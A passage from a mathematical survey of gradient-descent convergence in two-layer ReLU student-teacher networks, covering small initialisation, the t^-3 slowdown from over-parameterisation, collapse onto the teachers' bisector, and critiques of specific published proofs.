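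The proof first considers an infinitely wide network, where the distribution of student neurons stays symmetric when any coordinate changes sign. It then compares each student neuron in the finite network with a copy that starts at the same point but moves as if the network were infinitely wide. The distance between the two stays polynomially small throughout training. This connects the infinite-width analysis to finite networks, a connection that the general mean-field results lack. The symmetry depends on the absolute values in the target. The linear part of ordinary ReLU teachers would break it unless that part is removed first. The proof also requires the teachers to be orthogonal, and Li, Ma and Zhang leave other teachers to future work.

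The simulations used 30 teachers in 30 dimensions, 10,000 samples and students with absolute-value activations. With 100 students, the quadratic part of the error fell quickly, and the parts that identify individual teachers fell after a long plateau. With 60 students, twice the number of teachers, the latter parts remained large after 100,000 passes through the data. In 30 dimensions, a random student has about a 1 in 3 billion chance of starting within 30 degrees of a given teacher's line, so almost certainly none of the 100 students started that close to any teacher.

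## Small initialisation with a single teacher

With a single teacher, gradient descent does not need a close start if the starting weight vectors are very short, so it does not need the exponential width of the previous section either. Short vectors turn quickly, so every student points almost exactly at the teacher before it is long enough to disturb the others. However, the end of training is much slower with two or more students than with one.

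### One student

For one student w at angle θ to the teacher v, with Gaussian inputs and a fan-out weight of 1, the closed-form gradient gives

```
dθ/dt    =  − (π − θ) sin θ · ‖v‖ / (2π ‖w‖)
d‖w‖/dt  =  ‖v‖ ( sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ) / (2π)  −  ‖w‖/2
```

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. The angle decreases from any starting value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, and it decreases faster when the student is shorter. The bracket in the second line is positive at every angle below 180 degrees, so a very short student grows and cannot reach the origin, where the gradient is undefined.

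Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, prove that the angle between student and teacher never grows for any input distribution that is unchanged by rotation. Their proof pairs each input with its reflection across the student's direction. The student's output is the same on both inputs, so its effects on the student's direction cancel. The teacher's output is at least as large on the input that lies on the teacher's side as on the other. Each pair therefore turns the student towards the teacher or leaves its direction unchanged.

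Once the angle is bounded away from 180 degrees, the distance ‖w − v‖ falls exponentially. For a teacher of length 1, the theorem covers every start of length up to 2 that is not exactly opposite the teacher. A standard random start satisfies these conditions with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as d grows. Tian's 2017 condition, ‖w − v‖ < ‖v‖, holds for only about half of all short starts.

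The guaranteed speed is far below the true speed. For Gaussian inputs and a starting angle of up to 135 degrees, the theorem guarantees that the squared distance shrinks at a rate of about 0.00003, whereas the true rate near the teacher is 1.

### Inputs for which the argument fails

If the input distribution isn't rotationally symmetric, gradient descent can fail even with one student neuron. Yehudai and Shamir give an example in which each input is one of −e_1, …, −e_d, with equal probability, and the teacher outputs 1/√d on all of them. Each input involves only one coordinate of w. If the student is inactive on an input, the gradient for that coordinate is zero, so the student stays inactive on that input. A symmetric random start leaves it inactive on about half of the inputs, and almost certainly on at least a quarter if d is large. The loss then never falls below 1/(8d), a quarter of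 the loss of a student that always outputs zero.

In other cases gradient descent still recovers the teacher, but the proof fails. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in two dimensions on Gaussian inputs with mean (0, 1) and a teacher at (1, 0). The student reached the teacher, but from starting points such as (−1, 1) its angle to the teacher first increased. A convergence proof for such inputs would have to track something other than this angle.

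### Several short students

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studies m student neurons and one teacher neuron, with Gaussian inputs and all fan-out weights fixed at 1. The students' weight vectors start in random directions with lengths of about s.

While all students are short, their pushes on one another are negligible compared with the teacher's pull, and each student moves almost as if it were alone. If we also drop the small term −‖w‖/2, the two equations above imply that

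```
‖w‖ sin θ / (π − θ)   stays constant
```

The numerator is the length of the student's component perpendicular to the teacher. If the student starts at a right angle to the teacher, this length grows from s to at most 2s, and if it starts at 120 degrees, the upper bound is 2.6s. Meanwhile, the component along the teacher keeps growing. With s = 0.001 and a teacher of length 1, a student that started at a right angle is about 1.1 degrees from the teacher by the time its length reaches 0.1.

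The starting angle therefore hardly matters unless a student starts almost opposite the teacher, which is less likely when the input dimension is high. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of a random starting angle has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an angle below 60 or above 120 degrees puts the cosine more than five standard deviations from its mean of zero.

### The three phases

Xu and Du's global convergence theorem has three conditions. For a failure probability p, and up to constant factors, they are

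```
input dimension:        d  ≥  log(m/p)
initialisation scale:   s  ≤  ‖v‖ / m^4226
learning rate:          η  ≤  s² / (m^169 ‖v‖²)
```

The condition on d ensures that all starting angles are between 60 and 120 degrees and all starting lengths are between s/2 and 2s. The rest of the proof is deterministic and uses two small angles, ε₁ and ε₂, to describe what each phase passes to the next.

| Phase | Number of steps | State it passes on |
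|---|---|---|
| 1: turning | of order ε₁²/(mη) | Angles at most 4ε₁, students still short, projections on the teacher within a factor of 2 of each other |
| 2: growing | ln(1/(36ε₂))/(mη) | Angles at most ε₂, lengths between ‖v‖/(3m) and 3‖v‖/m, loss at most 20ε₂‖v‖² |
| 3: converging | unlimited | After T steps, loss at most of order m⁴‖v‖²/(ηT)³ |

In phase 1, the angle θ_i need not fall at every step, because close to the teacher the small gradient terms from other students can outweigh the term from the teacher. Xu and Du therefore show that sin²(θ_i/2) − ε₁² is at most its previous value times a factor below 1, a bound that still holds if the difference becomes negative. Once the students have turned towards the teacher, their projections on it all grow by nearly the same amount per step. This growth soon exceeds the initial differences between the projections, so they end up within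 a factor of 2 of each other.

Let H be the teacher's length minus the sum of the students' projections onto it. In each step of phase 2, every projection grows by about ηH/2, so H is multiplied by about 1 − ηm/2. As H shrinks, the teacher's net pull weakens, and one student may increase another's angle to the teacher. Xu and Du therefore bound the sum of sin²(θ_i/2) over all students. This sum grows by a factor of at most about 1 + 10mη per step, and phase 2 ends before the angles exceed ε₂.

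Phase 3 requires a lower bound on the gradient. Xu and Du compare the students with a nearby zero-loss network, in which each student lies on the teacher's line and keeps its share of the total. The distance to this network is at most of order L^(1/3), and moving towards it lowers the loss fast enough that the gradient must be at least of order L^(2/3). For gradient flow, this gives

```
dL/dt  =  − ‖∇L‖²  ≤  − c L^(4/3),     so     L  ≤  ( 3 / (c t) )³
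```

where c depends on m and ‖v‖. Zhou and colleagues had an earlier bound of order L for a modified network. That would give a loss of order 1/t and steps that also shrink like 1/t, whose total length is infinite, so a student could drift back to the origin. With the stronger bound, the steps shrink like 1/t² and their total length is finite. All lengths stay between ‖v‖/(4m) and 4‖v‖/m, so the students share the teacher and none of them becomes idle.

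The large exponents come from combining the phases. Phase 3 requires ε₂ to be of order m^−14. Phase 2 can multiply the sum of squared sines by about ε₂^−10, so ε₁ must be of order ε₂⁶/√m, or m^−84.5. The phase 1 proof then requires s to be of order ε₁^50‖v‖/m, which is m^−4226‖v‖. For two student neurons, this is about 10^−1272 times the teacher's length.

The actual requirement is probably much weaker. In the simplified calculation above, phase 1 needs only the third power of ε₁, not the 50th. Xu and Du also ran simulations with a teacher of length 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 for each starting weight and a learning rate of 0.05. The loss still appeared to fall as t^−3 for two or more students.

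### Why the loss falls as t^−3

The loss falls exponentially with one student but, surprisingly, not with two. Xu and Du explain this using two students that are mirror images, each at angle δ to the teacher. By symmetry, their components perpendicular to the teacher are equal and opposite. The students' sum approaches v exponentially fast, so we can assume it already equals v.

The closed-form gradient then has two sideways effects on each student. The term along the student itself shrinks its sideways part at rate 1/2. The other student, which is on the opposite side of the teacher, pushes it outwards at a rate equal to their gating overlap, (π − 2δ)/(2π). The two effects almost cancel, leaving a net rate of only δ/π. For small angles, the sideways part is proportional to δ, so

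```
dδ/dt  =  − δ²/π,     so     δ(t)  =  1 / ( 1/δ(0) + t/π )  ≈  π/t
```

The loss for this pair is about δ³‖v‖²/(6π), as a later section explains, so it falls as t^−3. If both students start at 30 degrees, their angles are 11 degrees at time 10, 1.7 degrees at time 100 and 0.18 degrees at time 1,000. A single student that starts at 30 degrees with the right length is within about a quarter of a degree of the teacher's direction by time 10.

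The initialisation scale determines the loss at which training slows down. Suppose two students of length 0.01 start on opposite sides of a teacher of length 1, at right angles to it. By the formula for short students, each sideways part grows to about 0.02. When each student has length 1/2, its angle to the teacher is about 2.3 degrees and the loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Training is fast up to this point, but halving the angle then takes about 80 units of time. At a smaller scale, the slow decay starts from a lower loss, so the slowdown matters only to someone who needs very high accuracy.

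### The lower bound and its condition

Xu and Du also prove a lower bound for typical starts, since the mirror-image pair might be an unlucky special case. Some starts do give exponential convergence. If all students already lie along the teacher, only their total length has to change. If all students are equal, they stay equal and behave like one student with a learning rate m times as large.

The theorem excludes these cases with a non-degeneracy condition. Let z_i be the component of w_i perpendicular to the teacher. Every z_i must start non-zero, and they must not all point in the same direction. In three or more dimensions, a Gaussian start satisfies this with probability 1. Let κ be the largest starting angle between two of the z_i, and let T₂ be the time when phase 2 ends. For m ≥ 2, under the same conditions on d and s as before, gradient flow has with high probability

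```
L(t)^(−1/3)  ≤  C · m^(17/3) / ( κ² ‖v‖^(2/3) ) · (t − T₂)  +  γ       for t ≥ T₂
```

where C and γ do not depend on t. The loss therefore cannot fall faster than t^−3, which matches the upper bound.

The proof follows the total disagreement between the students,

```
Z  =  Σ_{i<j} ‖z_i − z_j‖
```

Near the teacher, the gradient is almost the same for every student neuron, ½(Σ w_j − v). This shared gradient quickly corrects the sum of the student neurons but cannot change the differences between them. Those change only because some inputs activate one neuron and not another, and this effect is quadratic in the small angles. Z therefore decreases at a rate at most proportional to Z², so it is at least of order 1/t. The loss is at least of order Z³/(m⁵‖v‖), so it decreases no faster than order t^−3. With one student neuron, Z is always zero and this slowdown does not occur.

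The hardest step is to show that the z_i do not line up during training, which would bring the students close to the exceptional case of equal students, where convergence is fast. Xu and Du show that gradient flow increases the largest angle between any two z_i whenever that angle is below 90 degrees, so the z_i do not line up.

### Can extra students also speed up learning?

Wang and Abernethy (2020), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They also use one teacher and Gaussian inputs, but their activation is z² instead of the ReLU. They measure how long the students take to get near a solution, not how the loss behaves afterwards.

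With this activation, the gradient is almost zero for a student neuron near the origin. At first, each step multiplies the neuron's component along a teacher of length 1 by about 1 + 3η, and its perpendicular component by about 1 + η. A neuron's output scales with the square of its length, so m student neurons aligned with the teacher can match it together when each has 1/√m of its length. The experiments used ten input dimensions, η = 0.001 and starting lengths of about 0.01. At this growth rate, one student neuron would take roughly 1,900 steps to match the teacher, and ten would take roughly 1,500.

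Wang and Abernethy saw this advantage in training runs with 1, 3 and 10 students. It remained when they used the best learning rate for each width, so a larger effective learning rate does not fully explain it. Their theorem assumes that students barely affect each other early in training, which they checked numerically but did not prove.

This speed-up is compatible with the t^−3 result because the two concern different activations and different parts of training. Xu and Du's analysis also contains a similar speed-up, since H shrinks at rate m/2 in phase 2. With more student neurons, the network gets close to the teacher sooner but takes longer to remove the remaining error.

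A lemma by Wang and Abernethy states that, near the solution, the distance to the nearest zero-loss network falls exponentially for any number of student neurons. This cannot be right for two or more. Suppose the teacher neuron has length 1, one student neuron equals it, and a second student neuron has length 0.01 and is at a right angle to it. By their own gradient formula, one small gradient step of size η shrinks the second student neuron by a fraction of 0.0003η. The squared distance therefore falls by a fraction of 0.0006η, but under the lemma it should fall by about 1.86η.

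Xiong, Ding and Du (2023) prove a slowdown in a closely related problem in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*. With the activation z², the student network's output depends only on the matrix Σ w_i w_iᵀ, so learning the teacher means fitting this matrix to vvᵀ. They fit such matrices directly, using the squared difference between the student's and teacher's matrices as the loss. With exactly as many columns w_i as needed, gradient descent converges exponentially. With surplus columns and a small random start of scale s, the loss after t steps eventually stays above a bound of order (s²/t)². This bound is tiny when s is small, so the loss can appear to fall exponentially for a long time.

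The slowdown also depends on how the matrix is factored. Xiong and colleagues show that replacing XXᵀ with a product FGᵀ of two separately trained matrices restores exponential convergence, at a rate proportional to s², if F and G start unbalanced. Imbalance between the layers also speeds up convergence in Wang's ReLU example with one designated student.

### Finite data on one side of every boundary

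*Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) proves that the training loss on finite data converges exponentially for ReLU students of any width. It assumes that the training points span the input space and that each lies within 45 degrees of the teacher's weight vector. Both layers train by gradient flow, starting with |a_i| = ‖w_i‖, where a_i is neuron i's output weight and w_i is its input weight vector. The output weights keep their signs during training.

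Early in training, student neurons with negative fan-out weights turn away from the data until they are inactive on every point, and then stop moving. If a student has a positive fan-out weight and is active on at least one point at the start, it turns towards the average of the training points weighted by their labels. These students become active on all the data and then move together from near the origin to near the teacher. The proof shows that gradient flow keeps the sum of the vectors a_i w_i within a particular region and that the angles between the students do not grow.

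With standard random initialisation, the theorem's condition on the starting signs and directions holds with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, where m is the number of student neurons. For 20 neurons, this is 99.7%. The initialisation scale must be polynomially small in the width and exponentially small in the number of training points.

The t^−3 slowdown does not occur here because the active students are all active on every training point. Their combined output on the data is therefore linear, and the loss is zero as soon as Σ a_i w_i = v, even if the students point in different directions. At any fixed initialisation scale, the angles between them generally do not go to zero, so the training loss vanishes without exact recovery. The network can still be wrong on an input that activates only some of the students.

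Chistikov and colleagues prove that, as the initialisation scale goes to zero, the trained network approaches one in which every non-zero student is a positive multiple of the teacher, so recovery becomes exact in the limit. The student weight matrix of this limiting network has rank 1, the lowest possible for a network that fits the data. In experiments with 200 students and up to 1,024 input dimensions, the largest angle between active students at the end of training also fell as the scale decreased.

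Gradient flow from a very small start approaches a rank-1 network even for some datasets where a rank-2 network with zero training loss has a smaller total squared weight. When there are as many training points as dimensions, a condition on the angles in the data determines whether the rank-1 networks have the smallest total squared weight among all networks with zero training loss.

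## Small initialisation with several teachers

A student neuron with a very short weight vector turns quickly in the direction the teacher neurons pull it. With one teacher, this is the teacher's own direction, but with several, the pulls add up and the student turns towards a direction between the teachers.

Zhu and colleagues tried to extend Xu and Du's three-phase proof to k teachers by assuming that each student starts out clearly better aligned with one teacher than with the others, but the alignment step of their proof fails for two or more teachers. Li and colleagues prove that, with two teachers and two students, both students instead collapse onto the direction halfway between the teachers and separate only later.

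### A three-phase theorem for k teachers

As in Xu and Du's theorem, the students are ReLUs with fan-out weights of 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and gradient descent runs on the population loss. Zhu and colleagues add three assumptions:

- The teachers are orthogonal and have the same length ‖v‖.
- Each student starts at a clearly acute angle to one teacher (its own teacher) and within a tiny angle ζ of 90 degrees to every other teacher.
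- The number m_l of students belonging to teacher l is between m/(3k) and 3m/k.

A random start does not satisfy the second assumption. Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix that, in high dimensions, a random student is nearly perpendicular to all the teachers, including the nearest one. In low dimensions, a random student often makes an acute angle with the nearest teacher, but it is then rarely nearly perpendicular to all the others. Choosing starting weights that satisfy the assumption therefore requires some knowledge of the teachers.

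The theorem states that if the starting scale and learning rate are small enough, there is a time T* after which

```
L(T* + T)  ≤  C k^12 ‖v‖² / (ηT)³

‖v‖/(4 m_l)  ≤  ‖w_i‖  ≤  4‖v‖/m_l       for every student i of teacher l
```

The T^−3 rate is the same as for a single teacher. Doubling the number of teachers multiplies the loss bound by 4,096, so the guaranteed time to reach a given loss grows 16-fold. The second line means that the students of each teacher have lengths within a factor of 16 of one another, so they share the teacher roughly equally.

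The three phases follow those of Xu and Du. In phase 1, while each student neuron is still very short, it is supposed to turn until its angle to its own teacher neuron is at most 4ε₁. In phase 2, the students grow along their teachers, at angles of at most ε₂ to them. Phase 3 starts from a small loss and gives the T^−3 bound.

Phase 2 needs a new argument because the groups of students affect one another. For a single teacher, Xu and Du followed one number, the part of the teacher's length that the students did not yet cover. Zhu and colleagues follow one such shortfall H_l for each teacher. If every student points exactly at its own teacher, a student of teacher l grows at the rate

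```
½ H_l  +  (1/2π) Σ_j≠l H_j
```

The second term appears because a student also responds to the uncovered parts of the other teachers. The shortfalls therefore obey a matrix recursion, and its eigenvalues determine how fast they shrink. With m/k students per teacher, the differences between shortfalls shrink at rate (π − 1)/(2π) · m/k, and the sum of the shortfalls at rate (π + k − 1)/(2π) · m/k. For 4 teachers and 20 students, these rates are 1.7 and 4.9.

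### Where the alignment argument fails

For phase 1, Zhu and colleagues follow the cosine of the angle θ_i between student i and its own teacher. By the gradient formula, another teacher v_l changes this cosine at the rate

```
− (π − θ_il)/(2π) · cos θ_i · cos θ_il · ‖v‖/‖w_i‖
```

This term is zero if the student is at right angles to v_l, and small if the angle is within ζ of 90 degrees. The proof bounds the sum of these terms by a multiple of kζ and concludes that the effect of the student's own teacher outweighs them.

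But it uses this bound at every step of phase 1, whereas the assumption covers only the start. The induction tracks the students' lengths and their angles to their own teachers. It doesn't show that the students stay nearly perpendicular to the other teachers, which they don't. A teacher v_l perpendicular to a student pulls it with weight 1/4, compared with at most 1/2 for the student's own teacher. At first this pull doesn't change the student's component along its own teacher, but it gives the student a component along v_l.

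We can see how large this component becomes by using the proof's own bound on the length:

```
component along v_l after t steps:    at least about  η‖v‖t/4
length after t steps:                 at most  starting length + 2kη‖v‖t
```

By the end of phase 1 the starting length is negligible, so the cosine of the angle between the student and v_l is at least about 1/(8k). With two teachers, the student is then at most 86.4° from the wrong teacher. But a student within 4ε₁ of its own teacher must be at least 90° − 4ε₁ from the wrong one, and these bounds are incompatible because the proof sets ε₁ below about 10^−48 for two students and two teachers. The conclusion of phase 1 is therefore false under the theorem's assumptions, for any k of at least 2. Making ζ smaller does not help, since the calculation also applies to a student that starts exactly perpendicular to the other teachers.

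Phase 2 has the same problem, because its bound on the angles also uses ζ. Suppose a student of length 0.1 points exactly at v_1, and no student yet covers v_2, which has length 1. The net sideways pull is 1/4, so the student turns towards v_2 at 2.5 radians per unit of time. The matrix recursion is correct for perfectly aligned students, but students don't stay aligned while other teachers are uncovered.

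Phase 3 does not rely on near-perpendicular starting angles, so this objection does not apply to it. But it is a local result, because it requires the loss to be small already. Li and colleagues also group the paper with analyses that assume local convergence and so bypass the collapse.

Zhu and colleagues report experiments with 2 or 4 teachers, 12 to 40 students and 100 inputs. The students align with teachers, and then the loss falls. This is not evidence for phase 1 in particular, because students that collapse first and separate afterwards also end up aligned.

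The argument could work for a different activation. If students and teachers use |z|/2 instead of the ReLU, the weight of the pull is arcsin(cos θ)/(2π), which vanishes at a right angle. Let c_l be the cosine of the angle between a short student and teacher l. For orthonormal teachers, the gradient gives

```
d/dt ln(c_l/c_1)  =  ( arcsin(c_l)/c_l − arcsin(c_1)/c_1 ) / (2π‖w‖)
```

Since arcsin(c)/c increases with c, this is negative whenever c_l is positive and smaller than c_1. The student's initially stronger alignment with teacher 1 therefore grows, and its components along teachers nearly perpendicular to it stay small by comparison. With ReLUs, the linear part of the activation destroys this effect by pulling every student towards the sum of the teachers.

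### Two students collapse onto the bisector

Li and colleagues study this pull towards the sum. They use two teachers of length 1 at an angle α of at most 90 degrees, two students, and gradient flow on the population loss. The bisector v̄ is the unit vector halfway between the teachers.

While the students are short, their effect on each other is negligible. The teachers' combined pull then turns each student towards v̄ from every direction except v̄ itself and its exact opposite. Because short vectors turn quickly, this takes a time proportional to the starting length. The students then grow along v̄, and the sum of their lengths approaches

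```
r  =  (2/π) ( (π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2) )
```

at an exponential rate of 1, while the difference between their lengths stays almost constant. If the lengths were similar and tiny at the start, both students end up close to (r/2) v̄.

This point is a saddle, meaning that the gradient is zero but some small changes to the weights lower the loss. For orthogonal teachers, r is 1.51, so each student has length 0.755 and is 45 degrees from both teachers. The loss there is 0.089, which is 87% lower than the 0.659 when the students are near zero, even though no student is closer to one teacher than to the other.

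The collapse only requires that the starting lengths are small and within a constant factor of each other, and that neither student starts too close to −v̄. A Gaussian initialisation with a small enough scale meets these conditions with probability at least 1 − 6e^(−cd), where c is a positive constant.

Li and colleagues also prove a partial result for more neurons. Suppose k teachers have equal length and the angle between every pair is the same, at most 90 degrees. Then, to first order in the students' lengths, the loss of m students of fixed length is lowest when they all point in the teachers' average direction. With 20 orthogonal teachers, that direction is 77 degrees from each teacher. Li and colleagues don't prove that the students reach this minimum.

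### How long the students take to separate

At the saddle, a small gap between the students along v_1 − v_2 grows exponentially at rate

```
μ  =  4 sin(α/2) / (π r)
```

which is 0.60 for orthogonal teachers. Gaps in directions outside the teachers' plane grow half as fast. The closer together the teachers are, the slower the separation.

The gap starts growing before the students reach the saddle. For students of length ρ near the bisector, the gap's growth rate is μ r/(2ρ), which is large when ρ is small. As the length grows from its starting value r_init at a speed of about r/2, the gap grows by a factor of order r_init^(−μ). For orthogonal teachers, the gap grows by a smaller factor than the length does, so the angle between the students shrinks even though the gap widens. From the saddle onwards, the gap grows like e^(μt) until it is large enough for the students to move to separate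 teachers.

If a_init is the initial gap along v_1 − v_2, the time until the students are a fixed distance from the bisector is therefore

```
T_split  =  (1/μ) ln( r_init^μ / a_init )  +  bounded error
```

Li and colleagues prove this under some conditions on the start. In a Gaussian start, the gap along any one direction is about r_init/√d, which gives

```
T_split  ≈  (1/μ − 1) ln(1/r_init)  +  (1/(2μ)) ln d
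```

The table gives these leading terms for r_init = 10⁻⁶, leaving out the bounded error.

| Angle between teachers | μ | T_split, d = 100 | T_split, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.60 | 13 | 17 |
| 60° | 0.36 | 31 | 37 |
| 30° | 0.17 | 81 | 94 |

The input dimension matters only through its logarithm. If we instead fix the standard deviation of each starting weight, r_init grows with √d and the coefficient of ln d becomes 1/2 at every angle. Li and colleagues tested this with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴ and five random seeds per setting, and reported fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55. The time from the split to reaching the teachers hardly depended on d.

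The theorem requires both students to start on the positive side of the bisector direction and on opposite sides of the plane that separates the teachers. A Gaussian start meets both conditions with probability only 1/8. The paper leaves a bound that holds with high probability as an open problem.

The starting scale must also be small compared with 1/√d. The students' combined gap in the d − 2 directions outside the teachers' plane starts about √d times as large as their gap along v_1 − v_2. It grows half as fast, and by the time the students split, it has reached a size of order (r_init √d)^(1/2). If this is not small, the students may separate in directions unrelated to the teachers.

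### Can both results hold?

For two teachers and two students, the starts that Zhu and colleagues allow are among those that lead to collapse. A student at an acute angle to one teacher and nearly perpendicular to the other is less than 90 degrees from the bisector, so it is far from −v̄. The starting lengths are within a factor of 4 of each other. Zhu and colleagues set only upper limits on the starting scale and learning rate, so both can be small enough for gradient descent to follow the collapsing gradient flow. Their proof has the students almost exactly aligned with their teachers throughout phase 2, but Li and colleagues' proof puts them near the bisector, 45 degrees away.

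The two time estimates also conflict. These starts satisfy the sign conditions for T_split, and their initial gap is of order r_init because each student already favours a different teacher. The splitting time is then about 0.68 ln(1/r_init), which grows without limit as r_init shrinks, whereas the time T* in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues does not depend on r_init. In units of time, their phases 1 and 2 together last about ½ ln(1/ε₂), and they require r_init to be below ε₂^34. The students therefore need at least about 23 ln(1/ε₂) to separate, roughly 46 times as long as the two phases together.

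So the two papers cannot both be right about these starts, and the error is in the alignment phase. They agree on where training ends, since gradient flow recovers both teachers from almost every start in this case. Starting with a preferred teacher helps a student by removing the ln d term from the splitting time, but the student still takes the detour.

No proof covers the whole course of ordinary ReLU training from a small initialisation when there are more than two teachers. The calculation above rules out students aligning with individual teachers early in training, but it doesn't show how or when the students separate.

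### A linear target: two opposite teachers

The bisector is the most attractive direction for short students only while the two teachers are less than about 127.5 degrees apart. At 180 degrees there is no bisector. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) studies the linear function v·x, which two opposite ReLU teachers with opposite fan-out weights compute exactly, since [v·x]_+ − [−v·x]_+ = v·x. The two teachers are never active on the same input, so they do not interact.

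The pulls on a student at angle θ to v also combine in a simple way. The first teacher contributes (π − θ)/(2π) · v. The second contributes θ/(2π) · v, because both its direction and its fan-out weight are reversed. For a student with fan-out weight a_i, the total is

```
a_i ( (π − θ)/(2π) + θ/(2π) ) v  =  ½ a_i v
```

whatever the angle. A short student with a positive fan-out weight turns towards v, and one with a negative fan-out weight turns towards −v. The constant pull that made ReLU students collapse in the previous case now sends them to the right teachers.

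Training can still get stuck. If both students point along v, with a_1 w_1 = (c + 1)v and a_2 w_2 = −cv for some positive c, their combined output is [v·x]_+. This is correct on half of the inputs. On the other half neither student is active, so the output is zero and neither receives a gradient. The loss is ¼‖v‖², half of what it is when the students are near zero. Such points form a continuous family. The standard argument that gradient descent avoids saddles from almost every start does not apply to them, because it needs a direction of negative curvature and they have none. In one of the paper's simulations, students that started near 1.5v ended at a point of this kind.

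Tinaz and colleagues therefore follow the whole trajectory of ordinary gradient descent on both layers from a small random start. They prove that two students first align with v and −v, then grow, and finally converge exponentially, with a_1 w_1 approaching v and |a_2| w_2 approaching −v. If s is the starting scale, the number of steps before this exponential phase grows only with the logarithm of 1/s. To guarantee this, s only has to be below a constant times √‖v‖, which is a far milder requirement than being below a high power of 1/m.

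The theorem also holds for a fixed sample of n Gaussian inputs if n is at least a constant times d, with a failure probability that falls exponentially with d. Because gradient descent uses the same sample at every step, the weights depend on it, and a bound for one fixed set of weights would not be enough. Tinaz and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the sample and population gradients along the entire trajectory. Their bound tightens as the students approach the solution, so the students converge to the exact teachers rather than only reaching a neighbourhood of them.

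The main restriction is that the two fan-out weights must start with opposite signs. Randomly chosen signs would match half the time, and in the experiments training got stuck in exactly those cases. Two student neurons with positive fan-out weights can never output a negative number, so they cannot represent v·x.

With more students, the signs rarely all agree, and training usually reached zero loss in the experiments, but it did not recover the teachers. In a run with four students, none pointed along v or −v, but the students with positive fan-out weights added up to v and the others to −v. This is possible because any vector p and its opposite, with opposite fan-out weights, together compute the linear function p·x. Two such pairs, built from p and q, fit the target exactly whenever p + q = v, whatever the directions of p and q.

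## The last stretch, when several students share a teacher

Near a minimum, a smooth loss usually looks like a quadratic bowl, where gradient descent converges exponentially. This argument works when the student network has exactly as many neurons as the teacher, but it fails once two student neurons share a teacher neuron. Proofs of this last stretch therefore have to show in another way that gradient descent keeps making progress.

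*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proved both halves of this contrast for orthonormal ReLU teachers and Gaussian inputs. At exact width, the second derivative of the loss at a solution is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. Close to the solution, the squared gradient norm is therefore at least about 0.18 times the loss, so under gradient flow the loss decays exponentially at a rate of at least about 0.18.

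With a surplus student, two students can share a teacher in any proportion, so the solutions form lines along which the loss is flat. These lines alone would not prevent exponential convergence, which needs only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition that the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. But this condition fails when the students move sideways.

### Two students on either side of one teacher

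Let the teacher v have length 1, and let the students w_1 and w_2 lie in a plane with v, on opposite sides of it and each at a small angle δ to it, with w_1 + w_2 = v. If an input x activates both students, their outputs add up to v·x, which is the teacher's output. If x activates neither, the teacher is inactive too. The network is wrong only on inputs that activate exactly one student, and these lie within an angle δ of the teacher's boundary.

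Write ψ for the angle between the input and the boundary, measured in the plane of the three vectors, and ρ for the input's length in that plane. The student network's output is too high by about ρ(δ − |ψ|)/2. This error peaks on the boundary and falls to zero at |ψ| = δ. The boundary crosses the plane in two opposite directions and the average of ρ² is 2, so

```
L  =  ½ · 2 · (1/2π) · 2 ∫_−δ^δ (δ − |ψ|)²/4 dψ  =  δ³/(6π)
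```

Two of the three powers of δ in the loss come from squaring the error, and the third comes from the small fraction of inputs where the error is nonzero. A single student of length 1 at angle δ has an error of order δ on half of all inputs, so its loss is about δ²/4.

| Angle δ | Loss with one student | Loss with two students, one on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
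| 1° | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1° | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If each student is a distance h from the teacher's line, then δ is about 2h and the loss is 4h³/(3π). Its second derivative, 8h/π, goes to zero with h, so the loss has no curvature at the minimum in this direction. The squared gradient is δ⁴/(2π²), which is 3δ/π times the loss. This factor also goes to zero, which violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Safran and colleagues use the same construction, moving two students apart around a shared teacher, to prove that the condition fails near every solution in which no student is zero.

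The loss isn't even convex near these solutions. Suppose both students equal w/2, where w has length 1 and makes a small angle θ > 0 with the teacher. On the boundary w·x = 0 the students output zero, but the teacher is active on half of that boundary, so their combined output there is too low on average. Moving the students apart raises the output there and lowers the loss. By the gradient formula, the second derivative in this direction is −(2/π) sin θ, which is negative however close w is to the teacher. The same instability separated the two students at the saddle in the previous section.

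### Only displacements that cancel are flat

Most displacements from a solution do raise the loss quadratically. Suppose every teacher has the same number of students, each with an equal share, and move each student sideways by at most ε. Let g_l be the sum of the displacements of teacher l's students, and g the sum over all students. Safran and colleagues prove that the second derivative, measured along the line back to the solution, is at least

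```
¼ ( ‖g‖² + (1 − 2/π) Σ_l ‖g_l‖² )  −  order ε^2.5
```

If the displacements are independent and random, the average of Σ‖g_l‖² equals the total squared displacement, and the bound has the same constant as in the exact-width case, 0.09. The main term vanishes only if the displacements cancel within every group, as they do for the pair above.

Such displacements rarely arise at random, but training produces them. As in Xu and Du's lower bound for one teacher, gradient descent quickly corrects the sums g_l but leaves the differences between students in place. Safran and colleagues suggest adding a small random perturbation to every step, the same one for all students, which makes the sums non-zero again. They prove that this brings the students within any chosen distance of the solution if the ε^2.5 term is harmless. They conjecture that it is, and support the conjecture with experiments.

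### A local theorem for any number of students

Zhou and colleagues proved convergence without adding noise. They changed the network in two ways:

```
student:   f(x)  = Σ_i ‖w_i‖ |w_i·x|
teacher:   f*(x) = Σ_l |v_l·x|
```

The absolute value ensures that zero loss implies recovery (see the first section). Setting the fan-out weight to ‖w_i‖ keeps it non-negative and removes the kink in the loss at w_i = 0, so there is no need to prove that students stay away from the origin. Student i contributes the vector ‖w_i‖w_i, whose length is ‖w_i‖².

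These changes do not remove the δ³ problem. For the same pair of contributions, the error is twice as large as with ReLUs, and the loss is 2δ³/(3π).

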